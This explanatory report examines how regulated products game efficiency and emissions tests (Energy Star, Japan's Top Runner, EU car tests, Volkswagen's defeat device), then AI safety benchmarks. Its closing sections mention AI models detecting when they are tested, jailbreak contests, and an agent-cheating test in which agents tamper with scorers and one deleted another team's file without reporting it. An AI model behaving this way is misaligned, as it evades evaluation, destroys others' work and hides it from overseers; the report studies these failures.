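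EPA's *Revising or Establishing an ENERGY STAR Product Specification* (2018) presents outside comment as central to the process, but it also gives manufacturers a chance to argue for weaker requirements. In one revision of the window criteria, manufacturers objected to a proposed limit on heat loss in the northern US, arguing that it would require large investments and make certified windows too expensive to pay for themselves. NEEA's *ENERGY STAR Windows Doors and Skylights Version 7.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that, as a result, the final requirement was weaker than some had hoped. An EPA staff member noted that the market share of qualifying windows did not fall notably when the requirement took effect, so the revision had done little to make the label more selective. The EPA took the first steps towards another revision in 2014, shortly after finishing this one.

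### How refrigerator manufacturers responded

Houde found that refrigerators cluster at the Energy Star requirement, using federal and Californian data on the models on sale from 2003 to 2011. In the same data, manufacturers brought out models that met a new requirement the year the EPA announced it, and they dropped models that had lost the label. This speed suggests that they already had the technology.

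Houde estimated the label's value using sales records from a large appliance retailer. When the requirement rose in April 2008, 1,193 of the 2,752 refrigerator models in the 2008 records lost the label, although the refrigerators had not changed. Compared with models whose status stayed the same, their list prices fell by about 3.4% and the prices customers paid fell by 1.7%. With other adjustments for trends and model age, the estimated drops range from 1.7 to 5.9% for list prices and from 0.9 to 2.9% for prices paid.

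Models that lost the label became cheaper only relative to other models, whose prices rose. When Houde left out refrigerators that had never had the label, most of the estimated effects on prices paid were too small to distinguish from zero. The label therefore seems to have had some value to sellers, but not much.

Manufacturers also combined the label with features that have little to do with energy. About 25% of the refrigerator models that met the 2008 requirement had a stainless steel finish, compared with 9% of those that never qualified, and metal door handles were twice as common. The certified models did use 18% less electricity on average, but someone who wanted an efficient refrigerator often had to buy a more luxurious one.

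### The 2010 audit and independent testing

For most of Energy Star's history, manufacturers could certify products by sending the EPA a list of models that met the requirement. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested this system by submitting 20 fictitious products from invented companies. It obtained certification for 15 of them, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. A stricter requirement would not have prevented this, because nobody checked whether the products existed.

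The EPA responded by moving to third-party certification with independent testing. Manufacturers objected to the extra burden. According to Energy Star's page on developing specifications, by spring 2026 the label covered more than 75 product categories, all with independent certification.

Independent testing prevents false declarations, but it can't correct a flawed test procedure. Also in 2010, a few refrigerators lost the label because a problem with the test procedure had led manufacturers to underestimate their electricity use. An independent laboratory following the same procedure would presumably have made the same mistake.

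American Action Forum's *The Competitive Effects of Energy Star* discusses a *New York Times* report that the EPA planned to shut the programme down as part of a reorganisation under the Trump administration. In a March 2025 letter defending the programme, the Alliance to Save Energy (2025) put its budget at about $32 million a year and the savings on household bills at more than $40 billion. The savings figure comes from an advocacy group and depends on what people would have bought without the label. In spring 2026, Energy Star was still operating and the EPA was inviting comments on new requirements.

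The first Trump administration proposed to fund Energy Star by charging manufacturers for using the label. Houde's simulations suggest that such a fee could easily cover the programme's costs with little harm to the environment, but that consumers would pay almost all of it through higher prices.

### How Top Runner sets a target

Japan introduced Top Runner in 1998, when it revised its energy conservation law. The programme began with 11 product groups and covered 31 by 2015. The official handbook, *Top Runner Program* (2015), describes the procedure:

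1. The government selects products that Japan uses in large numbers, that consume a lot of energy, and whose efficiency needs particular effort to improve.
2. A working group divides them into categories and chooses a way to measure their efficiency.
3. With the industry's help, it measures all the products on the market and finds the most efficient one in each category, leaving out "specialty goods".
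4. It adjusts that product's result for the technical progress it expects, and sets a target year three to ten years ahead.
5. The working group publishes a draft for comment. The government then notifies the World Trade Organization and writes the target into its regulations.
6. After the target year, the government asks each manufacturer what it shipped and checks its average in each category.

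Setting a target generally takes about a year and a half, compared with the four to five years the EU needed for its 2019 labels. The handbook attributes the speed to a clear starting figure. Under a system of legal minimums, such as the American one, officials must show that every product can reasonably meet the standard.

Specialty goods include custom-made products, models that a company sells below cost to improve its image, and designs whose safety is unproven. The working group can also exclude a technology with a very small market share and an uncertain future, because a target based on it might drive ordinary products off the market.

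### A worked example

Suppose a working group is setting a target for medium-sized refrigerators. The most efficient model on sale uses 210 kWh a year, but it relies on a new kind of insulation and sells only a few hundred units, so the group excludes it. The next best uses 250 kWh. The group expects technical progress to reduce this by 4% within five years, so the target is 250 × 0.96 = 240 kWh.

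Five years later, one manufacturer ships three models:

| Model | Electricity per unit (kWh a year) | Units shipped | Total (million kWh a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 220 | 60,000 | 13.2 |
| Standard | 250 | 30,000 | 7.5 |
| Cheap | 320 | 10,000 | 3.2 |
| All | 239 on average | 100,000 | 23.9 |

The average is 23.9 million ÷ 100,000 = 239 kWh, so the manufacturer complies, although its cheap model uses a third more electricity than the target. Each cheap refrigerator is 80 kWh over the target and each efficient one is 20 kWh under it, so the manufacturer must sell four efficient ones to offset each cheap one. If 5,000 of its customers chose the cheap model instead of the efficient one, the average would rise to 244 kWh and the manufacturer would miss the target.

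IEA's *Top Runner Programme* presents this flexibility as a way for manufacturers to keep selling less efficient products where they have commercial reasons to. Manufacturers don't always use it. Amano and Ohashi found very few televisions below the target as the 2012 deadline approached, and suggest that manufacturers wanted to avoid any risk of missing the target, or could not control shop prices well enough to steer customers towards the right mix of products.

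Efficiency has often improved much more than the government expected. Refrigerators' electricity use fell by 43% between 2005 and 2010, compared with an expected 21%, and freezers' fell by 24.9% instead of 12.7%, according to bigEE, a website about energy efficiency in buildings. Petrol cars travelled 48.8% further on a litre in 2010 than in 1995, according to a briefing by Japan's Energy Conservation Center (ECCJ). The handbook gives an expected increase of 22.8%.

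These results could mean that the targets pushed manufacturers to improve, that the targets were too easy, or that manufacturers held back better products until the government finished measuring. *Japan's Top Runner Programme*, a summary on futurepolicy.org, reports that the government has never had to take enforcement action. It also says that manufacturers help set the targets, which makes perfect compliance weaker evidence of success.

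Enforcement is lenient. The government makes recommendations only to manufacturers that are large enough to affect national energy use and whose results are far below the target. It can then publish the recommendations and finally order a company to follow them.

The threshold also does not rise automatically when better products reach the market. The government has to start a new round of target-setting. *Japan to revise energy-saving targets for air conditioners* (The Nation Thailand, October 2021) reported that the targets for household air conditioners would change for the first time in 15 years, requiring about 30% more energy saving by fiscal 2027.

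### Heavier cars with easier targets

Top Runner sets looser targets for larger or heavier products. The handbook explains that if one limit covered all televisions from 15 to 21 inches, the most efficient 15-inch set would determine it, and manufacturers would find it very hard to make a 21-inch set that complied. Energy Star's requirement for refrigerators also depends on their size.

For cars, the target falls in steps as weight rises. Under the standards for 2010, a petrol car weighing between 1,266 and 1,515 kg had a target of 13.0 km per litre, while the next heavier category had a target of 10.5. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travels 12 km on a litre, missing its target by 1 km. If the manufacturer adds 20 kg, the car might travel only 11.9 km, but it would beat its new target by 1.4 km.

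Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for such changes among all new cars sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013. They counted the models at each weight, in 10 kg steps, and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the weights where the target dropped. At 1,520 kg, the first step to qualify for the 10.5 target, there were 3.75 times as many models as the curve predicted, and at 2,020 kg there were 8.5 times as many. When the government introduced new weight categories in 2009, the clusters moved to the new boundaries.

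Ito and Sallee estimate that manufacturers had made about 10% of models heavier, by an average of 110 kg, to reach an easier target. They counted models, not sales, so the share of cars on the road may differ. The 110 kg estimate is cautious in one respect, because they assumed that no car moved up more than one category.

This response made cars worse, whereas ordinary teaching to the test leaves a product unchanged. A heavier car burns more fuel, and although it protects its own occupants better, it is more dangerous to everyone else. Ito and Sallee calculate that if a tenth of the cars sold each year gained this much weight, about 103 more people would die over the lifetime of those cars, a rough figure based partly on American crash data.

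In 2009, Japan introduced a subsidy that gave buyers about $1,000 if the model they bought met the new target for its weight, or $700 for a kei car, the smallest class of Japanese car. Most of the larger cars that manufacturers modified to qualify became both more fuel-efficient and heavier. Kei cars had almost the same target whatever they weighed, and most of those that came to qualify improved their fuel economy and became slightly lighter.

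Replacing the steps with a smooth slope would remove the clusters, but companies could still get an easier target by adding weight. A single target for all cars would remove that incentive, but it would be much harder for large cars to meet. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, a single target worked best when a company that exceeded it could sell its surplus to one that fell short. Without such trading, weight-based targets did better than a single target.

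### Whether leaders hold back

Amano and Ohashi found that television efficiency jumped once the government had set its target, which fits the theory of the ratchet effect. Manufacturers knew how long to wait before improving efficiency because an industry group supplied the data for the target.

Amano and Ohashi estimated the incentive with simulations based on 854 television models. A target 10% stricter would have cost the makers of the most efficient sets an average of about $6 million a year each in one full-HD category, and $19 million in one lower-resolution category. Even if the stricter target had applied only to their rivals, these makers would have lost a little, because the rivals would have brought out efficient sets at fairly low prices.

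Yet the best lower-resolution sets showed no jump in efficiency, even though the leaders in that segment had more to lose from a strict target. Amano and Ohashi argue that the technology was mature and efficient sets were already cheap to make, so manufacturers earned more by selling them at once than a looser target would have saved them later. Buyers also valued efficiency. Depending on their income, households would pay between $157 and $260 more for a set 10 percentage points more efficient relative to the target, although it would save only about $74 of electricity over ten years. Part of that premium probably reflects other features of efficient sets, but it gave manufacturers a strong reason not to delay selling them.

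Holding back did not prevent rapid progress, since the average television introduced in 2011 used 52% less electricity than the average one from 2008. How long manufacturers had delayed is unclear because the data begin only ten months before the government set the target. The simulations also assume, among other simplifications, that each manufacturer treated the best product so far as the final target. The evidence that manufacturers had a reason to hold back is fairly good, but it comes from one product in one country and is weaker on how much harm the delay did. In Michaelis and Ziesemer's model, overall welfare even rises because price competition becomes tighter.

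Several features of Top Runner make waiting less attractive. A leader gains nothing by holding back a product if a rival is about to release one that is just as good. The program excludes specialty goods, so a company can sell an unusual design without raising everyone's target. When the government looked for the best-performing car, it left out alternative powertrains such as hybrids. Such exclusions protect innovators but can make the target too easy. The working group is supposed to compensate by considering the excluded technology when it estimates future progress.

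A worried leading company can also negotiate for more time or a smaller adjustment for progress instead of keeping a product off the market. But companies can lobby and hold back at the same time, as apparently happened among American carmakers in the 1970s.

Energy Star gives a single manufacturer less reason to hold back. A company with a tenth of the market could lower the certified share by at most ten percentage points, and it would have to give up the label on everything it sells to do so. A patented technology also cannot become the basis of a new requirement while only one company offers it. Manufacturers might still hold back models that far exceed the requirement, but the bunching in Houde's data cannot show whether they do.

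## Car emissions limits in Europe and the gap between laboratory and road

Until 2017, the European Union (EU) kept tightening its limits on car emissions but checked them with a laboratory test that it had last amended in the 1990s. European carmakers could improve their test results without changing the cars people bought, whereas Japanese carmakers could get an easier fuel economy target by making a car heavier. Official emissions in the EU fell quickly, while emissions on the road fell much less.

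### An old test with tighter limits

In the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a professional driver drove a car on rollers through a fixed series of speeds that imitated city traffic and then faster roads. The cycle lasted about 20 minutes and averaged 34 km/h. The fixed pattern made results comparable between laboratories, but it also meant that engineers knew exactly what the car would have to do.

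Laboratory tests measured carbon dioxide, which rises in proportion to the fuel a car burns, and pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and come mainly from diesel engines. The EU lowered the nitrogen oxide limit for diesel cars from 0.50 grams per kilometre in 2000 to 0.25 in 2005, 0.18 in 2009 and 0.08 in 2014.

The carbon dioxide limit applies to the average of all the cars a manufacturer sells in a year, as under Top Runner. After about ten years of voluntary targets and little progress, the EU announced a binding limit in 2007 of 130 g/km by 2015, followed by 95 g/km by 2021. No carmaker met the first limit at the time. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, put the average fine at €1,250 per car if carmakers had left their fleets unchanged. The industry's average instead fell below 130 g/km two years early.

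The test rules left carmakers a lot of room to improve their results. The rules did not expressly forbid submitting a modified car, so carmakers removed optional equipment to save weight, taped over seams, took off side mirrors and over-inflated the tyres. Carmakers also paid the firms that ran the tests.

Many of these tricks exploited the coast-down test, in which a car rolls freely and slows down. A car on rollers meets no wind, so the laboratory sets the rollers to imitate the resistance measured in the coast-down. Independent testers found higher resistance than the carmakers had declared. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) reports that one study attributed more than a third of the gap between laboratory and road to the declared resistance figures, and another attributed more than half to tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory. Air conditioning also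 stayed off during the laboratory test, and engines that switch off when the car stops saved more fuel there than in ordinary traffic.

### How the gap grew

Tietge and colleagues work for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation that began comparing official and real fuel use in 2012. Their 2019 report combined data from 15 sources, covering about 1.3 million cars in eight European countries. The data came from drivers' online logs of fuel purchases, companies' fuel-card records, and road tests by magazines and motoring clubs.

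New cars emitted about 8% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and 39% more in 2017. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Mock and colleagues, 2017) reported a gap of 42% for 2016, the highest figure published in the series, but the next edition used a larger dataset and estimated that year's gap at about 40%.

The size of the gap depends on how people drive. When the Spanish website km77.com lowered the top speed in its road tests, it found a gap of 24% for 2017 models instead of 48%. Company cars showed a gap of 42% and private cars 36%, partly because people drive company cars faster and have less reason to save fuel.

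The growth of the gap is harder to explain by driving style. Since 1996, Touring Club Schweiz, a Swiss motoring association, has driven popular models for about 3,000 km each, and it says its driver and driving style have not changed. The gap in its tests grew by about 35 percentage points in two decades, although it tests only about 20 cars a year. The ICCT found that the gap jumped when carmakers redesigned a model, which suggests they prepared each new version more carefully for the test.

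### How much of the improvement was real

Tietge and colleagues estimated average road emissions for each year by applying the laboratory-road gap among German drivers to the EU's official figures. The table shows how much of the official improvement also appeared on the road, based on their estimates.

| Period | Fall in official emissions (g/km) | Fall in road emissions (g/km) | Share that was real |
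|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2007 | 11 (170 to 159) | 2 (182 to 180) | 18% |
| 2007–2010 | 19 (159 to 140) | 11 (180 to 169) | 58% |
| 2010–2017 | 21 (140 to 119) | 6 (169 to 163) | 29% |
| 2001–2017 | 51 (170 to 119) | 19 (182 to 163) | 37% |

Slightly more than a third of the improvement was therefore real. The binding limit still seems to have helped, because road emissions fell by about 1.7 g/km a year after 2007, compared with only 0.3 g/km a year before. But most of this progress came early. Carmakers may have made the cheapest real improvements first, then relied more on improving test results alone. Fuel prices and the recession also affected what people bought in those years, so the limit may not have caused the whole fall.

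In 2013, when official emissions were already below the 2015 limit at 127 g/km, cars emitted an estimated 166 g/km on the road.

### How carmakers met the carbon dioxide limit

A carmaker can lower its average emissions by changing prices to sell more of its efficient models, making cars smaller and less powerful, adding fuel-saving technology, or gaming the test. Reynaert (2021), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, used prices, sales and vehicle characteristics from 1998 to 2011 to work out which of these methods European carmakers chose.

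Official emissions fell by 14% after the EU announced the limit. Reynaert found that neither price changes nor smaller cars explained the fall. Fuel-saving technology improved twice as fast as before according to official figures, but only 30% of the extra improvement occurred on the road. Reynaert attributes the other 70% to gaming.

Reynaert also modelled the car market to estimate the limit's overall effect. The policy aimed to cut emissions by 18% but cut them by 5%. That cut was worth less than the losses to carmakers and buyers. The balance became slightly positive when Reynaert included effects such as less local pollution and congestion, and the fuel savings that buyers tend to undervalue.

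In the model, a stricter test would have cost carmakers and buyers more but cut emissions enough to make the policy worthwhile. A single limit for all carmakers would have cut emissions by 11%. The actual limit, like Japan's, was looser for makers of heavier cars, which made it harder to comply by selling more small cars. Germany, whose carmakers make heavier cars, had lobbied for the looser limit, while France and Italy opposed it.

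### Who gains from a gamed test

Reynaert and Sallee measured the gap with fuel-card records from 266,000 drivers in the Netherlands. The gap rose from about 12% for cars released in 1998 to almost 55% for those released in 2014, and they conclude that around 65% of the official gains since the policy began were false. Most of the drivers had company cars, which may explain why this estimate of the gap is larger than the ICCT's.

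To rule out worse traffic or changes in driving as the cause of the growing gap, Reynaert and Sallee compared cars of different ages driven in the same month. Newer designs still had much larger gaps. The gap grew at every major carmaker and by similar amounts across models, so gaming had apparently become normal practice in the industry.

They also modelled a carmaker's decision about how far to game. In simplified form, it keeps gaming until

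h′(g) = λD + M

Here g is the amount by which the official figure understates real emissions, and h′(g) is the cost of understating them by one more gram. D is the number of cars sold, λ is what the carmaker saves per car when its official figure falls by a gram, and M is the extra profit from buyers who believe the lower figure. Without a limit, λ is zero and the carmaker gains only by fooling its customers, whereas a limit lets it gain even if no customer is fooled.

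A stricter limit usually raises λ because each further real improvement costs more than the last. Suppose the first 10 grams of real savings cost a carmaker €20 per gram on each car, and the next 10 cost €50 per gram. If the limit requires a cut of 10 grams, a trick that takes 10 grams off the test result saves €200 per car. If the limit requires 20, the same trick replaces the more expensive improvements and saves €500. Tightening a limit without changing the test therefore increases the reward for gaming the test. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, a limit roughly tripled how much one carmaker benefited from gaming while all the others were honest.

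They found that car buyers as a group gained from the gaming, because it let carmakers meet the limit with less expensive technology and pass some of the savings on through lower prices. The lower prices outweighed what buyers lost by choosing a car on false information, even when the gaming fooled them completely. Without a limit, gaming would hurt buyers, who would pay more for a car that seems more efficient than it is.

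Tietge and colleagues estimate that the gap costs an average driver about €400 a year in unexpected fuel costs. This is consistent with the finding because the estimate compares actual fuel costs with those implied by the official figures. If carmakers had complied honestly, drivers would have paid less for fuel but more for their cars.

Reynaert and Sallee value the emissions cuts that appeared in the laboratory but not on the road at about $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014. Many European governments base car taxes on official emissions, and the gap cost 11 of them about €10 billion in revenue in 2016. Honest carmakers also lose because they have to spend more than their rivals to meet the same limit.

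### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen illegally installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests from signs such as a steering wheel that stayed still while the wheels turned. With this software, called a defeat device, the cars cleaned their exhaust properly during the test but much less on the road. Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested.

Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, found the excess emissions by driving three diesel cars in the US with portable measuring equipment. In 2014, they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both cars had passed laboratory tests. Regulators investigated, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The chief executive resigned,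 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the US, and the scandal cost it more than €30 billion.

The legal flexibilities of the NEDC affected far more cars than Volkswagen's cheating did, since every major carmaker had a large gap between laboratory and road results. Prosecutors who could punish Volkswagen could do little about a carmaker that taped over the seams of a test car when the rules allowed it. Reynaert and Sallee suspect that carmakers also felt safe because their rivals were doing the same. American regulators could hardly have taken most new cars off the market, as they quickly did with Volkswagen's illegal diesels.

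Some practices were harder to classify. Several carmakers' diesel cars reduced exhaust cleaning in cool weather, supposedly to protect the engine. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a setting was illegal if it operated for most of the year under normal driving conditions.

### The new test, road tests and fuel meters

The EU began replacing the NEDC with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) in September 2017 and required the WLTP for all new cars a year later. The WLTP uses a longer, faster cycle and stricter rules for preparing the car, but it is still a laboratory test with a known pattern. CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) reported that ICCT researchers expected the new test to roughly halve the gap but warned that new loopholes could let the gap grow again.

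The change of test created another way to game the rules, because the EU planned to set its 2025 limit as a percentage cut from results on the new test. A carmaker with high results in 2020 would get an easier limit later, which is the same incentive that produces the ratchet effect. *Ending the cheating and collusion*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, warned that inflating the starting figures by 10 g/km would wipe out more than half of the fuel savings expected by 2025. The final law used emissions measured in the laboratory as the starting point, because carmakers could declare higher figures.

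The new test also makes the limits hard to compare. The same car generally gets a higher figure on the WLTP than on the NEDC, so the change from 95 g/km (NEDC) to about 93 in 2025 (WLTP) is a bigger tightening than the numbers suggest. newmobility.news' *ICCT half-year CO2 results* (2025) also attributes the small difference to a generous conversion between the two tests. The adjustment for weight has been reversed and now gives heavier cars a lower limit. BMW's limit is 88 g/km, while Renault, whose cars are lighter, gets 96.

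Since September 2019, most new cars in the EU have also had to pass a test of nitrogen oxide emissions on public roads, measured with portable equipment. The EU at first allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and later tightened this. Traffic, weather and route vary, so engineers cannot tune a car to one pattern. The road test does not limit carbon dioxide.

Since 2021, new cars have had meters that record how much fuel they use and how far they travel. National authorities must also test cars already in use to check their official carbon dioxide figures.

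### Whether the gap has reopened

The WLTP greatly reduced the gap at first. Based on fuel use logged by German drivers, cars registered in 2018 emitted 30% more CO2 than their NEDC figure but only about 8% more than their WLTP figure (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026, *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*). By 2023, the WLTP gap among these drivers had grown to 12%, and it seems to have stabilised in 2024.

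Fuel meters in the cars show a larger gap. Díaz and colleagues analysed meter data from almost 8 million cars and found that non-plug-in cars emitted 18% more than their official figures if registered in 2021, and 19% more if registered in 2023. The data probably include more company cars than the German logs do. The gap for non-plug-in cars has grown only slightly and remains much smaller than under the NEDC.

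Plug-in hybrids, which can run on battery power or fuel, have a much larger gap. Those registered in 2021 emitted 3.7 times their official figure on average, and those registered in 2023 about 5 times. The gap exists mainly because the official calculation assumes people drive on electricity far more than they do.

Suppose a plug-in hybrid emits 150 g/km when it runs on fuel. If the rules assume that people will drive it on electricity 80% of the time, its official figure is 30 g/km. If they actually do so 30% of the time, it emits 105 g/km, or 3.5 times as much. If the manufacturer then fits a bigger battery, the assumed share might rise to 90% and the actual share to 40%. The official figure would fall to 15 g/km and actual emissions to 90 g/km, which is six times the official figure. The gap can therefore grow even when real emissions fall, but in this example the carmaker gets credit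 for a 50% cut when emissions fell by only 14%.

In two steps, in 2025 and 2027, the EU is correcting its assumption about how much plug-in hybrids drive on electricity. The assumption lets a carmaker use these cars to lower its official average emissions even if their owners rarely charge them. Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* puts plug-in hybrids' real emissions at only 14% below those of conventional cars.

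Official emissions from new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by 15%. Excluding fully electric cars, official emissions fell by 16% and real emissions by an estimated 1%. The 1% is probably too low, because the 2018 estimate relies on German drivers' logs and the 2023 estimate on fuel meters, which show a gap between official and real emissions 5 to 7 percentage points larger than the logs do for the same years. Correcting for this would raise the 1% to roughly 6%, still far less than the official fall.

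Electric cars therefore account for most of the recent improvement in real-world emissions, and they have no exhaust emissions for laboratory tests to understate. According to the European Environment Agency, they also account for most of the fall in the official average to 96.7 g/km in 2025.

The European Commission has to assess by the end of 2026 whether it could, from 2030, adjust each carmaker's results using fuel-meter data. Díaz and colleagues suggest starting as early as 2027 and giving a carmaker a stricter limit if the gap between its laboratory and road emissions grows. Carmakers would then gain little from new ways to lower emissions only in the laboratory. But they would keep the benefit of the existing gap, because the proposal targets only growth in the gap.

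## Safety tests of AI models

Researchers who test AI models for safety tend to write new tests rather than raise the thresholds on old ones, because the best models often reach the top of a test's scale so soon that raising the threshold is no longer useful. By contrast, the European Union kept tightening its emissions limits while leaving an old test in place.

### How a safety test works

Testers usually start with a set of *prompts*, the messages a user might send to a chatbot. Some are direct requests for something harmful, such as instructions for a bomb, and others are disguised requests. The testers pass the model's answers to a grader, which decides whether each one breaks the rules. The grader can be a person but is often another AI model, because people are slow and don't always agree. If 30 answers out of 1,000 break the rules, the failure rate is 3%.

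Some newer tests are for *agents*, AI models that can take actions such as running programs or deleting files. The testers give the agent a task, and the grader examines what it did. Other tests measure dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers. A high score on these tests means the model may need stronger safeguards.

Grading errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time, and the grader catches every failure but also flags 2% of safe answers. The measured failure rate will be about 3%, and two-thirds of the reported failures will be false alarms. If the developer halves the real failures, the measured rate only falls to about 2.5%.

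### Why tests fill up

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combined five existing *benchmarks* (standard tests used on many models) to evaluate 24 language models. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) gives more recent HELM Safety results, on a scale where 1 is the safest. Models from 2024 scored between 0.63 and 0.98, and models from 2025 between 0.84 and 0.98. The weaker models narrowed the gap, but the leading models had almost no room to improve even when the benchmark was new. Stanford HAI warns that the benchmark may no longer meaningfully separate the leading models.

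Models took longer to solve nearly all of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks. When researchers published Cybench in 2024, the best model solved 17.5% of the tasks. According to *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), Anthropic was calling it "saturated" by 2026 and reporting pass rates near 100% for its Claude Opus 4.6 model. Once a test of a dangerous ability is saturated, it can no longer show that a new model is safe enough to release with ordinary safeguards.

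IIHS made its side test harder by using a heavier, faster barrier. A set of prompts has no equivalent setting to adjust. Testers can write harder prompts, but that creates a different test whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. Published prompts can also end up in the data that developers use to train the next model. So researchers keep producing new tests. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used in evaluations of the leading models by March 2024.

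Models seem to approach perfect scores more slowly on tests with human attackers. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, pays people to *jailbreak* models, or get them to do things their developers trained them to refuse. In a spring 2025 contest, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3.4% (Gray Swan, 2025). In November 2026, 157,308 of 5.7 million succeeded, or about 2.8%.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
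|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety, mean score (higher is safer) | 0.63 to 0.98 for models from 2024 | 0.84 to 0.98 for models from 2025 |
| Cybench, tasks passed (higher is more dangerous) | 17.5% for the best model in 2024 | Near 100% in 2026 |
| Gray Swan contests, successful attacks (lower is safer) | 3.4% in spring 2025 | 2.8% in November 2026 |

The two contests used different models and tasks, so the small fall in the rate doesn't measure progress. The rate stayed well above zero, probably because attackers learn too. As they improve, the contest becomes harder for models by an amount nobody controls.

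Evaluations can also avoid saturation by using a scale with no maximum. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably. This scale has no maximum because developers can always make their safeguards more expensive to break.

### AILuminate's hazards and hidden prompts

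AILuminate is the closest thing in AI to a crash-test rating. Its developer, MLCommons, is a nonprofit association of companies and academics that began with tests of computing speed. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe the first full version, which covers 12 hazards:

- Physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, and suicide and self-harm.
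- Non-physical hazards: non-violent crimes, defamation, hate, privacy and intellectual property.
- Hazards that depend on context: sexual content, and unqualified advice on matters such as health, law, money and elections.

MLCommons has more than 24,000 prompts per language. It publishes half for practice and keeps the rest for the official test. Several AI models grade the answers together, so that no single company's model can bias the results towards that company's products. MLCommons also keeps the details of the grader secret, so that developers cannot use a copy of it to filter out answers that would lose points.

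The hidden prompts are not completely secret, because many models run only on their developers' computers and testers have to send the prompts there to get an answer. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the ways a benchmark can fail. IIHS doesn't have this problem, because it can crash a car without the manufacturer present.

MLCommons has rules against gaming its safety tests. Developers must not tune a system to refuse questions selectively on the tested topics. They must advertise a grade only for the configuration that earned it, and they must label results from old versions as obsolete. MLCommons can permanently ban a system if its developer breaks these rules, but it relies partly on developers' declarations. Euro NCAP does the same when carmakers confirm each year that a car is unchanged.

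### How AILuminate's threshold can move

Four of the five grades compare a system with a reference. To set it, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring "accessible" models, meaning those with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that anyone can download fairly freely. The reference score is the worse of their two failure rates. The grade then depends on the ratio

S* = S(system) / S(reference)

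where S is the percentage of answers that break the rules. The highest grade, Excellent, instead requires a fixed failure rate of at most 0.1%.

The boundaries in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a related test, imply a reference of about 15.4%. The last column of the table shows what would happen if small open models improved and the reference fell to 4%.

| Grade | Ratio to the reference | Failure rate, reference at 15.4% | Failure rate, reference at 4% |
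|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Not used | At most 0.1% | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 | At most 7.7% | At most 2% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 | 7.7 to 23.1% | 2 to 6% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 | 23.1 to 46.3% | 6 to 12% |
| Poor | 3 or more | 46.3% or more | 12% or more |

Suppose a system breaks the rules in 84 of 1,200 answers, or 7%. Its ratio is 7 / 15.4 = 0.45, so it is rated Very Good. With the lower reference, the ratio is 7 / 4 = 1.75, and the same system is rated Fair.

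Like Japan's Top Runner program, this rule bases its threshold on the best products of a certain kind, but the leader cannot tighten it alone. If the best small model fails 5% of the time and the second best fails 15%, the reference stays at 15% even if the leader improves to 1%. Companies that make only large, closed models have no influence on the threshold, so they have no reason to hold back safety improvements. A company that makes both kinds could in theory keep its small model less safe to protect its large model's grade, but this would also help all its rivals.

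The threshold changes only when MLCommons recalculates it, and there is little sign so far that it has done so. In mid-2026 the safety test was still at version 1.0. The jailbreak test was still a draft, although MLCommons had planned to release version 1.0 of it in the first quarter of that year. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives English grades for 15 systems from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Four earned Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor.

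The top of the scale also gives developers little incentive to improve. In the worked example, every system with a failure rate between 0.1% and 7.7% gets the same grade. A developer at 7% would have to cut its failure rate by a factor of 70 to reach the next grade, so it may stay where it is, like Houde's refrigerator manufacturers.

A perfectly safe system might not be able to earn the grade Excellent. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the grader flags many safe answers as unsafe, because they designed it to miss as few real violations as possible. If it wrongly flagged even 1% of safe answers, a perfectly safe system would have ten times the failure rate that Excellent allows. These errors matter less for the relative grades, because they also raise the reference score.

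### Gray Swan's cheating rates

AILuminate grades single answers, so it misses failures that occur while an agent works through a long task. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, with private test items.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test for cheating. Each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

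Gray Swan's main figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds the figures for Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7.

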